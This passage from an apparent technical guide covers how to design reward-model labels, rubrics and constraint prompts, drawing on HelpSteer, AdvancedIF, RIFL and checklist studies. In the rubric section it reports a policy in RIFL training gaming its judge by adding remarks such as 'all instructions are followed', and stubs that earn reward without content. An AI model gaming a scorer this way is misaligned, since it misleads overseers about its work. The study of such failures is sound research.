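|---|---|---|---|
| A, explanation with five numbers | Yes | 3 | B, C and D |
| B, fuller explanation with eight numbers | No | 4 | C and D |
| C, five digits | Yes | 0 | None |
| D, one vague sentence | No | 1 | C |

B and C tie on UltraFeedback's instruction-following but now differ in every column. If the reader's software discarded any answer without exactly five numbers, B would be no more useful to that reader than D. Only the last column would change, so a developer could keep the first two sets of labels and collect new preferences for a different kind of user.

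Some developers will also want to rate factual accuracy, because a rater can find a confident but false explanation useful. The definition should then cover only false statements and leave out the part of HelpSteer's correctness definition about including "everything required". HelpSteer2's guidelines sensibly add a box where raters mark how confident they are in their correctness rating, with the lowest setting for facts they couldn't verify.

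### Attributes of which more is not better

Verbosity and complexity ratings describe an answer without judging its quality, unlike accuracy ratings, where higher is better. The HelpSteer guidelines define verbosity relative to what the user expects, so two answers of the same length can get different ratings. In the example about the song, "No" has a verbosity of 0 and is the better answer. For "Explain why the sky is blue", an answer with a verbosity of 0 would probably leave out something the user wanted.

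Verbosity ratings don't establish whether more verbosity is better, and Nvidia has used them in both directions. In 2023 Wang and colleagues trained a policy to write answers with requested attribute values, and normally requested 4 for all five attributes, including verbosity. In 2024 they combined the outputs of a 70-billion-parameter reward model into one score, after searching for weights that did well on a preference benchmark. They gave verbosity a weight of −0.4 and complexity +0.55, so the combined score favours expert vocabulary even when the user is a child.

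There are good reasons to rate verbosity anyway. Wang and colleagues argue that a model that has to predict wordiness separately can learn to tell it apart from quality, whereas a model trained on bare preferences may confuse the two. But a negative weight also pays for leaving things out, and a stub like C collects the full benefit. An alternative is to score the distance from a target. If v is the verbosity rating and t the level that suits the prompt, the score is

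fit = −|v − t|

This score is highest when the answer is the right length and falls as the answer gets shorter or longer. Somebody has to set the target length t for each prompt, so it may be easier to ask raters whether the answer is too short, about right or too long. If the user has stated a length, it is a constraint and belongs among the yes/no questions.

### Writing a rubric for each prompt

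HelpSteer and UltraFeedback apply the same attributes to every prompt. Later work on instruction-following has often used rubrics specific to each prompt instead. A useful list of hiking suggestions and a useful staff schedule have to meet different requirements, and raters asked for a general usefulness rating must each work out what those requirements are.

*AdvancedIF*, a benchmark from Meta (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,645 conversations with rubrics of up to 20 criteria, all written by experts. Having experts write rubrics for a large training set would cost too much, so He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick on several thousand expert rubrics and used it to write the rest. They compared the model's criteria with those of experts on held-out prompts, using the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's criteria that experts also wrote with the share of the experts'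 criteria that the model found. Fine-tuning raised F1 from 0.639 to 0.790, but the generated rubrics still contain some criteria that experts would leave out, or lack some they would include.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes two ways to produce rubrics without experts. In the first, a language model turns the instruction into a list of yes/no questions. In the second, four models of different sizes answer the instruction, then a larger model is asked to list the ways an answer could fail and weight each from 0 to 100 by importance. In a manual comparison on 50 instructions, the second method's checklists won 56 per cent of the time and the first method's 38 per cent. Training on the second method's checklists also worked better on two tests of constraints and about equally well on a third.

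Human authors can do more about badly worded criteria. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules from Surge AI, a company that supplies expert-written data. Three of these rules apply to any rating guideline.

A criterion should test the smallest unit that is still meaningful. If a rubric splits "air scatters blue light more strongly than red" into "mentions scattering", "mentions blue light" and "mentions red light", an answer that says air scatters red light more strongly than blue will pass all three.

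Criteria should also follow the user's intent. In one of Mehta and colleagues' examples, a user who fluently summarizes an economics article in Spanish asks for help improving their Spanish. A rubric based only on the words "improve my Spanish" would reward lists of beginner vocabulary. Mehta and colleagues' rubric writers therefore read several answers first and restate in their own words what the user wants and why.

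Finally, the author should test each criterion on the judge. The author grades a reference answer by hand and checks that the judge gives the same grade, then edits the answer so that the verdict should change and checks that it does. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged "his heart", so the author had to define alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds.

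### What training on rubrics has achieved

The method in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* scores an answer on each item by prompting a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, for a number from 0 to 100. It repeats this 25 times and takes the mean. Where a program can check the item exactly, the program's result, 0 or 100, is averaged in. With s for an item's score and w for its weight, the answer's total is

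total = Σ w·s / Σ w

For each of a large set of real users' prompts, the answer with the higher total was chosen as the better of two, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained with DPO on the pairs that differed most. For comparison, other versions of the model were trained on pairs labelled by Skywork and ArmoRM, two learned reward models, the second of which mixes several rewards. The judge also labelled pairs by averaging its ratings for the four UltraFeedback attributes and, separately, by giving each answer one overall score.

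| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge, four attributes | 69.1 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| Judge, one score | 68.9 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

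The first three tests measure how well the model meets stated requirements, and the IFEval score uses the strictest count. The last two measure win rates on general requests, adjusted for style or length.

Only the checklist improved on the starting model in every column, though by just 0.1 on IFEval. The title is stronger than the table supports, because Skywork did better on both general tests. Skywork's labels made the model more pleasing and less compliant, the opposite of what verifier rewards did to Tülu 3. The comparison with the four attributes is the most useful for choosing a scheme, since both schemes used the same judge and source of prompts. The checklist scored about four points higher on each of the constraint tests, about the same on Arena-Hard and slightly lower on AlpacaEval. A rubric for each prompt therefore seems to help with specific requirements, with little sign that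 it improves general quality.

He and colleagues trained a policy with reinforcement learning, which gives it more opportunity to exploit the scorer. In their method, rubric-based instruction-following learning (RIFL), a fine-tuned judge checks every criterion, and the reward is 1 if the answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise. After this training, Llama 4 Maverick met every criterion on 58.1 per cent of AdvancedIF prompts, up from 51.4 per cent. Its score on MultiChallenge, a test with longer conversations, rose from 37.4 to 40.3, and its IFEval score barely changed. None of these tests measures usefulness separately, so the results don't show whether the answers also became more useful.

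Mehta and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria, including needs that the prompt leaves unstated. They report that the model gained 15.5 percentage points in the share of criteria it met on held-out prompts, 8.4 on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge. These gains are large for so little data, but Surge AI sells such rubrics and also supplied the experts for AdvancedIF, so the gain on that benchmark partly reflects a shared idea of what a good criterion is.

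The two groups disagree about partial credit. He et al. tried a reward equal to the share of criteria met, which scored only 53.6 on AdvancedIF. They report 55.7 for an equal mixture of this reward and the all-or-nothing one, although its three category scores average 52.8. Partial credit did better than all-or-nothing in one category, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation. The benchmark counts only perfect answers, which favours a reward that does the same. Mehta et al. prefer partial credit because it lets the policy learn from the difference between meeting 28 of 30 criteria and meeting 15.

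The length of the rubrics may explain some of this. Suppose a policy meets each criterion 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. With 7 criteria, about the average in AdvancedIF, it meets all of them 21 per cent of the time, and almost every group of 16 answers contains at least one perfect answer. With 19 criteria, the median in ComplexConstraints, it meets all of them only 1.4 per cent of the time, and about four groups in five contain no perfect answer. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the policy would learn nothing from those groups when trained with GRPO.

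### Cost, coverage and consistency

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) object in *LIFT* that AdvancedIF and ComplexConstraints depend on expert authors, which limits their size and makes them hard to extend to new subjects. Every prompt in ComplexConstraints needed a draft, a rubric and a second expert's review. Generated checklists avoid this work, but scoring still takes substantial computing time. Grading the pairs for the checklist experiment took 92 hours on eight H100 processors. Using 5 samples per item instead of 25 reduced this to 40 hours but made the gains on FollowBench less reliable.

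Scoring takes even more computation in reinforcement learning, because the policy keeps generating new answers. Scoring a group of 16 answers to a single prompt against a rubric of 19 criteria takes 304 judgements. A reward model with a fixed list of attributes processes each answer once and returns all its scores together.

A rubric can include requirements that a general list would not, but one drawn from the instruction tends to omit whatever the instruction doesn't mention. On safety prompts, the checklist scores matched human preferences only 71.4 per cent of the time, compared with 93.0 per cent for Skywork.

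A fixed list of attributes is more consistent than rubrics that vary by prompt. A usefulness score of 3 is meant to mean the same thing for every prompt, whereas 80 per cent on one rubric may be much harder to reach than 80 per cent on another. The difference hardly matters for GRPO, which compares answers to the same prompt, but it matters for a reward model that has to learn one scale from many prompts. Judges also make mistakes when they apply rubrics. Llama 4 Maverick's verdicts on individual criteria agreed with those of human experts with an F1 of 0.515 before fine-tuning and 0.728 after.

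A multi-attribute reward model can easily combine the two approaches. The yes/no questions about constraints form a small rubric for each prompt, and the average of the answers can serve as the label for one fixed compliance output. Raters can also use a few content criteria to guide the usefulness rating, which keeps its fixed scale. Developers then need these resource-intensive judgements only when they collect the labels, instead of every time the policy writes an answer.

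### When a rubric repeats the fault

A rubric does not by itself ensure that useful answers score higher than useless ones. A rubric for the prompt about the sky could have three criteria: the answer has exactly five numbers, writes all its numbers in digits, and uses no bullet points. Answers A and C meet all three, while B and D meet two. This rubric has more items than the original verifier but ranks the answers the same way, so GRPO would still reinforce the row of digits as strongly as the explanation.

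Suppose we add two criteria about content: the answer says that air scatters blue light more than red, and it connects this to the colour of the whole sky. A meets all five criteria, B four, C three and D two. If the reward is the share of criteria met, the advantages are about +1.34 for A, +0.45 for B, −0.45 for C and −1.34 for D. Training now discourages C. C explains nothing but still earns 0.6, more than D, because three of the five criteria concern form.

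Published rubrics can have the same weakness. He et al. show a rubric for a request for hikes in the Ozarks. Its seven criteria cover the number of hikes, the style of the headings, the number of paragraphs, the order, the presence and format of the walking times, and the replacement of two trails from an earlier list. No criterion covers whether the trails exist or whether the descriptions would help anyone choose, so an answer with eight invented trails could pass unless the judge checked. He et al. deliberately left factual accuracy out of their benchmark, which is reasonable for a test of instruction-following, but a reward also needs to cover it.

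Even rubrics with content criteria have needed revision. Models trained on early versions of the checklists sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added an item to every checklist, with the maximum weight, on whether the response addresses the request directly and suits its context. During RIFL training, the policy began to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge. In response, He and colleagues added one criterion against such self-praise and another against answers that break off. They report that this solved the problem, but they support the claim with examples rather than counts.

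Developers can test a rubric before any training by adapting a method from Mehta and colleagues, who edit an answer until the verdict should flip. For each prompt, the author writes the emptiest answer that still meets every stated constraint and scores it with the rubric. If it scores close to a good answer, the rubric needs more criteria about content, or more weight on the ones it has.

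## Collecting the labels and checking that they measure different things

Raters who dislike an answer may mark it down on every question, so separate questions about compliance and usefulness can still produce nearly identical labels. Careless raters add random errors that hide real differences between answers. HelpSteer2 is useful for studying both problems because Nvidia published figures for several stages of its data collection.

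### Raters, and how many per answer

Nvidia hired its raters through Scale AI, a company that supplies human-labelled data. For the original HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues accepted only people who passed an English assessment and a training course, which ended with a test on 35 sample answers. One person then rated each answer. For HelpSteer2, they wanted at least three ratings per answer, because their early experiments suggested that agreement between raters was crucial for training. If the three helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated the answer. Each answer received 3.41 ratings on average, and the project needed about 1,000 raters, compared with 200 for HelpSteer.

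To make the work less demanding, they also cut the number of answers per prompt from four to two, and had each rater score both in turn. A rater who has seen both answers can make the gap between the ratings match the gap in quality. But a mediocre answer may look good beside a terrible one.

The raters had no programming expertise and worked only in English, so Wang and colleagues removed prompts that contained code or were in other languages. Expertise matters more for judging usefulness than for checking hard constraints. Anyone can check that a response lists five numbers, but a rater who knows no physics may give a 4 for usefulness to a fluent but false explanation of why the sky is blue.

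An entry test can also catch raters who merge the two questions. For the prompt about the sky, the test should include answers like B, the full explanation with eight numbers, and C, the row of five digits. A rater who marks B as compliant or C as non-compliant has probably judged the answer as a whole instead of counting the numbers.

### Ratings, preferences and written reasons

After rating two answers, the HelpSteer2 raters chose between them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released these choices in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The choices ranged from "slightly better" to "much better" in each direction. Raters could also reject both answers as invalid but couldn't declare a tie.

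The preferences mostly followed the ratings. The correlation between the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. But in 45.5 per cent of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the raters still consistently preferred one answer. Two answers can both deserve a 3 and still differ in quality, so preferences record small differences that a five-point scale misses. Only the ratings show whether both answers were good or both were bad.

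Wang and colleagues forced raters to choose so that they would look harder at small differences. Ties can still occur when each pair has several raters, because opposite choices cancel out. The average rounded to 0 in 22 per cent of samples, and they left these out of training. A tie option matters more for a developer who can afford only one rater per pair, because there is no second choice to cancel out the first.

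Raters also preferred the second answer more often than the first, in 41.6 per cent of cases against 36.5 per cent. This may be because stronger models wrote more of the second answers, or because raters favour whatever they read last. Shuffling the order for each rater would prevent either cause from biasing the labels.

Each rater had to write a reason for the preference. These reasons are most helpful for checking the labels. If a rater prefers A to B "because B has eight numbers", the developer knows that compliance decided the choice. The reasons are less helpful as training data, because a model that learned to write such a reason before choosing picked the better answer less often than models trained on the labels alone.

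### Measuring agreement

Raters can agree by chance. If two people each answer "yes" to a compliance question 80 per cent of the time without looking at the answers, they will still agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people actually agree on 84 per cent of answers, κ is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. For the HelpSteer2 ratings, Wang and colleagues used a version of κ that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1.

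| Value of κ | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The improvements included clearer guidelines for edge cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear and whether coherence depends on earlier turns of the conversation. Wang and colleagues also kept only the three ratings closest to each other for each answer, out of as many as five. Scale AI had at least two people review every annotation and discarded the work of raters it considered untrustworthy or who often disagreed with others. Nobody knows how much of the rise from 0.465 to 0.706 came from the guidelines alone.

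In the final filtering, Wang and colleagues removed about 10 per cent of the samples because the helpfulness ratings for at least one answer still differed by more than 2 points. Over the whole project, they and Scale AI excluded about half of the annotations. The finished dataset has 21,362 rated answers to 10,681 prompts.

The low κ for coherence doesn't necessarily mean that raters were careless about it. Almost all the answers were coherent, with an average rating of 3.64 out of 4 and a standard deviation of only 0.65, compared with 1.27 for helpfulness. If two raters use the scale in the same way, the weighted κ is approximately

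κ = 1 − D / (2s²)

where D is the average squared difference between their ratings and s is the standard deviation of the ratings. With D at 0.5 for both attributes, κ would be about 0.85 for helpfulness but only 0.41 for coherence. The raters would be equally far apart in both cases, but on coherence there is less variation for them to agree about.

Compliance labels have the same problem if nearly every answer complies. Two raters who each say "yes" 95 per cent of the time and agree on 96 per cent of answers have a κ of only 0.58. Developers should also look at raw agreement and make sure the sample contains enough answers that break a constraint.

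### What filtering removes

Selecting the ratings that agree raises κ even if the raters are no better. If five people picked ratings from 0 to 4 at random, at least three of them would fall within one point of each other about 89 per cent of the time. Selection alone raised κ for the HelpSteer2 preferences from 0.489 to 0.843 when Wang and colleagues kept the three closest choices for each pair and dropped pairs where even those were far apart. It rose to 0.878 when they also dropped pairs that averaged to a tie.

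Discarding outliers still makes sense when carelessness causes them, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters can also disagree because their tastes differ. For example, in *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in model judges, seven people agreed that one answer was more cautious and the other more direct, but split two to five on which was better overall.

People could split in the same way over answers A and B if some want exactly five numbers and others want the fuller explanation. Removing pairs on which people disagree about overall preference would then delete the ones that show how they weigh compliance against usefulness. It would be safer to filter on disagreement about compliance, which usually means somebody made a mistake, and to keep split preferences along with the number of votes on each side.

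### What changed in HelpSteer3-Preference

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 pairs, more than four times as many as in HelpSteer2-Preference. It includes science, programming and 13 languages other than English, so general raters were no longer enough. Science raters needed a relevant degree, code raters needed software engineering experience, and raters of other languages had to be fluent in them. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions rated responses. They could search the web to check facts but could not use language models.

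Three to five raters again judged each pair on the same preference scale and wrote a reason, now 10 to 50 words long. The filtering was similar. The final κ was 0.890, and the same caution about selection applies.

The guidelines came closer to measuring compliance by adding a tick box, under correctness, for an answer that "misses one or more specific prompt requirement(s)". This is more specific than anything in HelpSteer2, but there is only one box for the whole answer, and a "requirement" could mean either part of the request itself or a constraint on the answer.

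The guidelines also told raters to base their preference mainly on the difference in overall helpfulness, a rating that already accounted for every other attribute. This makes the labels more consistent, but it means the preference can add little independent information. A developer who wants to learn how people trade off compliance against usefulness shouldn't tell raters how to make that tradeoff.

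The choice of vendor may also affect the labels. Scale AI's raters mostly chose "better", while Translated's raters, who handled the other languages, gave weaker preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the answers closer in quality.

### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression influences their ratings of separate attributes. Psychologists have documented it in human raters since Edward Thorndike's 1920 work. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites that work as a reason to give a model judge one criterion at a time. In a reward model's training data, the effect could lead raters to label useless answers non-compliant and helpful ones compliant, regardless of whether they followed the instructions.

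Correlations between attributes are the obvious place to look for it. Wang and colleagues report how strongly each attribute correlated with helpfulness in the two HelpSteer datasets:

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

The square of the correlation between two ratings is the share of the variation in one that a linear formula can predict from the other. In HelpSteer, correctness alone predicts about 72.7 per cent of the variation in helpfulness. Wang and colleagues found that all four attributes together predict 73.0 per cent, so the other three barely improve the prediction.

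In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness are hard to tell apart. Their ratings correlate at 0.94, about what one would expect if the raters had answered the same question twice. If two raters' helpfulness ratings correlate at about 0.79, as the κ suggests, a standard formula for averaged ratings gives a correlation of about 0.92 between the averages of two separate groups of three raters.

That doesn't prove a halo effect. False answers are seldom helpful, so the two attributes should correlate somewhat. The guidelines also describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating" and count completeness as part of correctness, which makes similar scores more likely. Wang and colleagues say the correlation rose from 0.85 to 0.94 because the answers were better. They argue that once nearly every answer is coherent, accuracy decides which ones are helpful. Averaging several raters would also have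 raised the correlation, because it reduces random error.

Any halo effect didn't extend to every attribute. In HelpSteer2, verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness, although the same people rated both. Raters seem able to separate a descriptive question from their general opinion of an answer, which is another reason to ask them something specific, such as whether the answer contains exactly five numbers, rather than how well it follows instructions.

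Model judges show halo effects too. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese exam essays on five competencies, along with 1,400 English essays. He measured halo as the correlation that remained between a judge's sub-scores after a statistical model had accounted for factors such as essay quality and judge severity. In his planned comparison, the models showed at least as much halo as trained human raters. But when he compared models and people on the same scoring scheme, he found no credible evidence that the models were worse, and he regards the question as open. Scoring each competency in a separate call halved the halo. This is a preprint about essays, and the test of separate calls was unplanned, but separate calls are easy to adopt.

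An irrelevant cue can raise some scores and lower others. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models rated research proposals, and a label saying who wrote a proposal raised its scores for novelty, excitement and overall quality but lowered its score for feasibility. A developer who looks only for scores that rise together would miss this kind of bias.

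For human raters, the equivalent of separate calls is to have different people rate compliance and usefulness. If that costs too much, the same people can rate all the answers for usefulness first, with the constraints hidden, and rate them for compliance later.

### A check with invented numbers

For hard constraints, a verifier lets us distinguish a halo effect from a real relation between compliance and usefulness. Suppose raters score 100 answers for usefulness, with a 3 or 4 counting as useful, and judge whether each answer meets its constraint. A verifier checks the same constraints.

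| Verifier's result | Usefulness | Answers | Raters say it complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Useful | 30 | 29 |
| Complies | Not useful | 30 | 19 |
| Does not comply | Useful | 10 | 4 |
| Does not comply | Not useful | 30 | 2 |

Over all 100 answers, the raters' compliance labels correlate with usefulness at 0.47, but the verifier's results correlate with it at only 0.25. Compliant answers are more often useful in this sample, but the raters exaggerated the relation.

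The decisive test uses only the 60 answers that passed the verifier. All of them comply, so accurate compliance labels would all be "yes", and occasional mistakes should be equally common among useful and useless answers. But the raters wrongly failed 11 of the 30 useless answers and only one of the 30 useful ones, which gives a correlation of 0.42 between compliance labels and usefulness. If they had wrongly failed one answer in each group, the correlation would be zero. A reward model trained on these labels would learn that uselessness is a sign of non-compliance.

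If the verifier's own results had correlated with usefulness at 0.9, a high overall correlation would be due to the sample, not the raters. The sample would contain too few answers that comply but are useless, or that are useful but don't comply. The developer would need different answers, because better guidelines wouldn't fix the sample.

The verifier's results serve as the final labels for hard constraints, so this check is mainly useful for finding raters whose labels on soft constraints are likely to have the same fault. Soft constraints have no verifier, but the developer can compare labels within and between raters. If compliance and usefulness labels correlate at 0.6 when the same person gives both, but at 0.3 when different people give them, the gap suggests that the raters' general impressions are affecting both labels. A low correlation is reassuring only if the raters also agree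 with one another on each question, because random ratings also correlate weakly.

### Human and model labels

Developers often replace human raters with a model judge, as the UltraFeedback team did with GPT-4. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that a small set of careful human labels can be more useful than a large set from a model. They trained two multi-attribute reward models based on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma, one on about 20,000 human-labelled samples from HelpSteer2 and the other on 240,000 GPT-4-labelled samples from UltraFeedback. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score, the model trained on human labels scored 55.8 per cent and the other scored 50.6 per cent.

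Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so neither model had learned much that the test could detect. The result reversed with a larger base model, Mistral 7B, which scored 66.0 per cent when trained on the human labels and 76.3 per cent when trained on the GPT-4 labels. The two datasets differ in their prompts, answers and attributes as well as in who labelled them, so neither result isolates the effect of human labels.

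RewardBench may favour GPT-4's labels, since *HelpSteer3-Preference* points out that GPT-4 helped decide which answers were correct in some of the benchmark's harder pairs. That probably doesn't explain the whole reversal, because Mistral also did better with the GPT-4 labels on a second benchmark, RM-Bench, by 57.2 to 52.0 per cent.

Human-labelled datasets also differ greatly. In tests by the HelpSteer2 team, the same 70-billion-parameter base model scored 88.8 per cent on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2 and 66.1 after training on the original HelpSteer. It scored 73.9 after training on HH-RLHF, a set of more than 160,000 human comparisons from Anthropic. The 22.7-point gap between the two HelpSteer datasets is larger than either of the differences Zhang and colleagues found. The prompts and answers changed here too, but the comparison suggests that careful collection matters at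 least as much as whether people or models supply the labels.

Wang and colleagues have objected to using GPT-4 to label data since the first HelpSteer. In 2023 they noted that nobody had established GPT-4's biases as a rater, that people often had not checked its labels in existing datasets, and that OpenAI's terms forbade using its output to develop competing models. In 2025 they added that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and picks the better answer on RewardBench only 86.0 per cent of the time. The accuracy figure is for an old model, and a current judge may do better.

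Other weaknesses have persisted in newer models. Sunkavalli's judges had similar correlations with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient differed by 219 points on a scale of 1,000. Upgrading a model to a newer version shifted its scores by up to 133 points. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated the same answer ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common score. The ratings also clustered near the top of the scale, which produced many ties. Averaging repeated ratings makes them more stable, but Sunkavalli found it doesn't make them more accurate.

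Still, there is a good case for model labels. Zhang and colleagues, who favour human data, concede that a process as demanding as HelpSteer2's is hard to scale up. If the guidelines change, a model can relabel the whole dataset. It can also rate compliance and usefulness in separate calls, so the first rating can't influence the second, as it can when one person gives both.

Beyond the hard constraints, a developer can sensibly use a model judge for most soft constraints and usefulness ratings, and people for overall preferences and a sample of everything else. The human sample also helps correct the judge's severity. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays with human scores were enough to remove most of the error that such a correction can remove, and that rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five version changes he studied. The correction adjusts for a judge that is too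 harsh or too lenient, but not for one that ranks answers differently from people, so the developer still needs human labels to test whether the judge ranks the right answers highest.

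## Writing constraint-based prompts and pairing the answers

Even with perfect labels, a reward model can't learn to distinguish compliance from usefulness if the two go together in every answer in its training data. They mostly do go together when the prompts are ordinary. For example, "Explain why the sky is blue" contains no constraint that an answer could break, so the answers differ only in how well they explain it.

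The most informative pairs contain one answer that complies with the prompt and another that is more useful but doesn't comply. Ordinary prompts rarely produce such pairs. Suppose 2 per cent of the answers to a prompt comply without being useful, and 3 per cent are useful without complying. About one in 830 randomly drawn pairs will then contain one of each (2 × 0.02 × 0.03). If a difficult constraint raises the two shares to 20 and 25 per cent, one pair in ten will.

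A developer can also add constraints only where they are needed. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes a tutor model that examines pairs of a policy's answers and appends one constraint to the prompt when the answers no longer differ in quality.

Adding the constraint to an existing request also lets the developer give the usefulness raters the request without the constraint.

### Assembling the prompts

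To build training prompts, Pyatkin and colleagues took requests from the public data used to train Tülu 3 to follow instructions. They drew the constraints from 54 templates, 25 of them IFEval's and 29 new ones they call IFTrain. A program picked a request at random, appended up to six constraints and filled in their variables, such as the N in "the word should appear N times". Most of their experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts.

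IFBench, the research team's test set, was built the same way but with more human checking. Its requests come from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a collection of real users' chats with a chatbot. Some constraints came from people outside the team, who described what they had tried with models. The team kept only constraints that a Python function can check. A person then confirmed that each constraint suited its request, since a rule about code, for example, doesn't fit a request for a summary.

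The training prompts had no such check, which is probably why they include oddities like the flower-shop question with its 972-word requirement. A policy can learn from such a prompt, but a rater will struggle to say which of two answers is better overall, because no real user wants either. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that their constraints can seem contrived.

Random combination also produces contradictions. One IFTrain template forbids repeating any word, while another requires a given word to appear N times. No answer can satisfy both if N is greater than 1. Pyatkin and colleagues keep a dictionary of conflicting constraints so their program never combines them.

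A list of conflicting pairs can miss a conflict among three constraints. Any two of "at most five sentences", "at most ten words per sentence" and "at least 80 words" are compatible, but all three are impossible together, since five sentences of ten words make only 50 words. The audit in *LLM-as-a-Tutor* would catch this because it checks whether a single answer can satisfy the new constraint, all the earlier ones and the original instruction. It also checks whether the constraint preserves the instruction's intent. It doesn't reject a constraint just for making the task harder.

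Three of the 29 IFTrain templates are instructions to copy the request instead of answering it, so they don't belong in this kind of dataset.

A language model can rephrase the finished prompt to sound more natural, but someone has to check the result. When Goldstein and colleagues tried this, the model sometimes applied the prompt's constraints to its own rewrite. For example, it might return a request for a document in capital letters with the request itself in capital letters. They left the rewriting step out of their released data.

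### How many constraints, and with what values

IFEval's prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench's at most two. Pyatkin and colleagues still found that policies trained with up to five or six constraints per prompt did better on both benchmarks than policies trained with up to three.

One reason to use fewer constraints when building preference pairs is that a model may rarely meet them all. In *MDP-GRPO* (2026), a model without special training met all the constraints on fewer than 10 per cent of prompts with four. The chances multiply, as with long rubrics. If a model has a 60 per cent chance of meeting each of six constraints, 16 samples would include an answer that meets all six for only about half of the prompts.

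Pyatkin and colleagues collected answers from five models. Of the prompts the models fully complied with, 54 per cent had one constraint and only 2 per cent had five. The models also tended to succeed on the same easy prompts and fail on the same hard ones, so few prompts had both a compliant and a non-compliant answer. A developer who can collect only a few samples per prompt should therefore rely mostly on prompts with one to three constraints.

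The values in the constraints matter as well as the number of constraints. For example, Pyatkin and colleagues trained policies on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested them on limits of 1 to 20. These policies did worse than policies trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range alone, and often better.

Varying the values in the constraints also helps when training a reward model. If every prompt about the sky asked for exactly five numbers, the model could learn to reward five numbers regardless of the prompt. If a prompt instead says "include exactly eight numbers", B complies and A does not, so the model has to use the constraint to predict the label.

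### Constraints taken from existing answers

Contradictions and poor fits are less likely if the constraints come from an existing answer. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) used this approach, called constraint back-translation, to build the VerInstruct dataset. They sampled 25,000 instructions with answers from four public datasets. Llama 3.1 70B then generated constraints that each answer already satisfied, such as its style. Because language models are poor at counting, a script produced the length constraints from each answer's length.

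If the model describes the answer correctly, at least one good answer satisfies all the constraints. Peng and colleagues removed instructions with fewer than two constraints, which left about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. About 78 per cent of the constraints are soft.

The method yields only constraints that ordinary answers happen to meet, which limits variety. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports 8,887 code-checkable constraints in about 5,000 VerInstruct prompts, or 1.78 per prompt. Three types make up 71.5 per cent of them: containing a phrase, having a set number of paragraphs and beginning with particular words. Few of these are hard enough to make an answer's compliance differ much from its usefulness. A developer could use back-translated constraints for most prompts and add some difficult ones from a list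 like IFTrain's.

### Checking the answers

Peng and colleagues check hard constraints with programs and soft ones with a language model. Qwen2.5-72B wrote the programs, and a manual review found almost no errors. The reasoning model QwQ-32B reads the answer and decides whether it satisfies all the soft constraints.

They tested this division of labour on a set of instructions, each with two answers, one of which followed the instruction better. The test set is also called IFBench but is unrelated to the one by Pyatkin and colleagues. The figures below are the percentages of pairs in which each method picked the right answer.

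| Method | Worse answer breaks only hard constraints | Worse answer breaks only soft constraints | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Programs for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

Guessing would get half of the pairs right, so the lower figures probably mean that ties counted as misses. The combination is clearly the best of the three, but it still does poorly on soft constraints, at 48.1 per cent, and these are where a human sample matters most.

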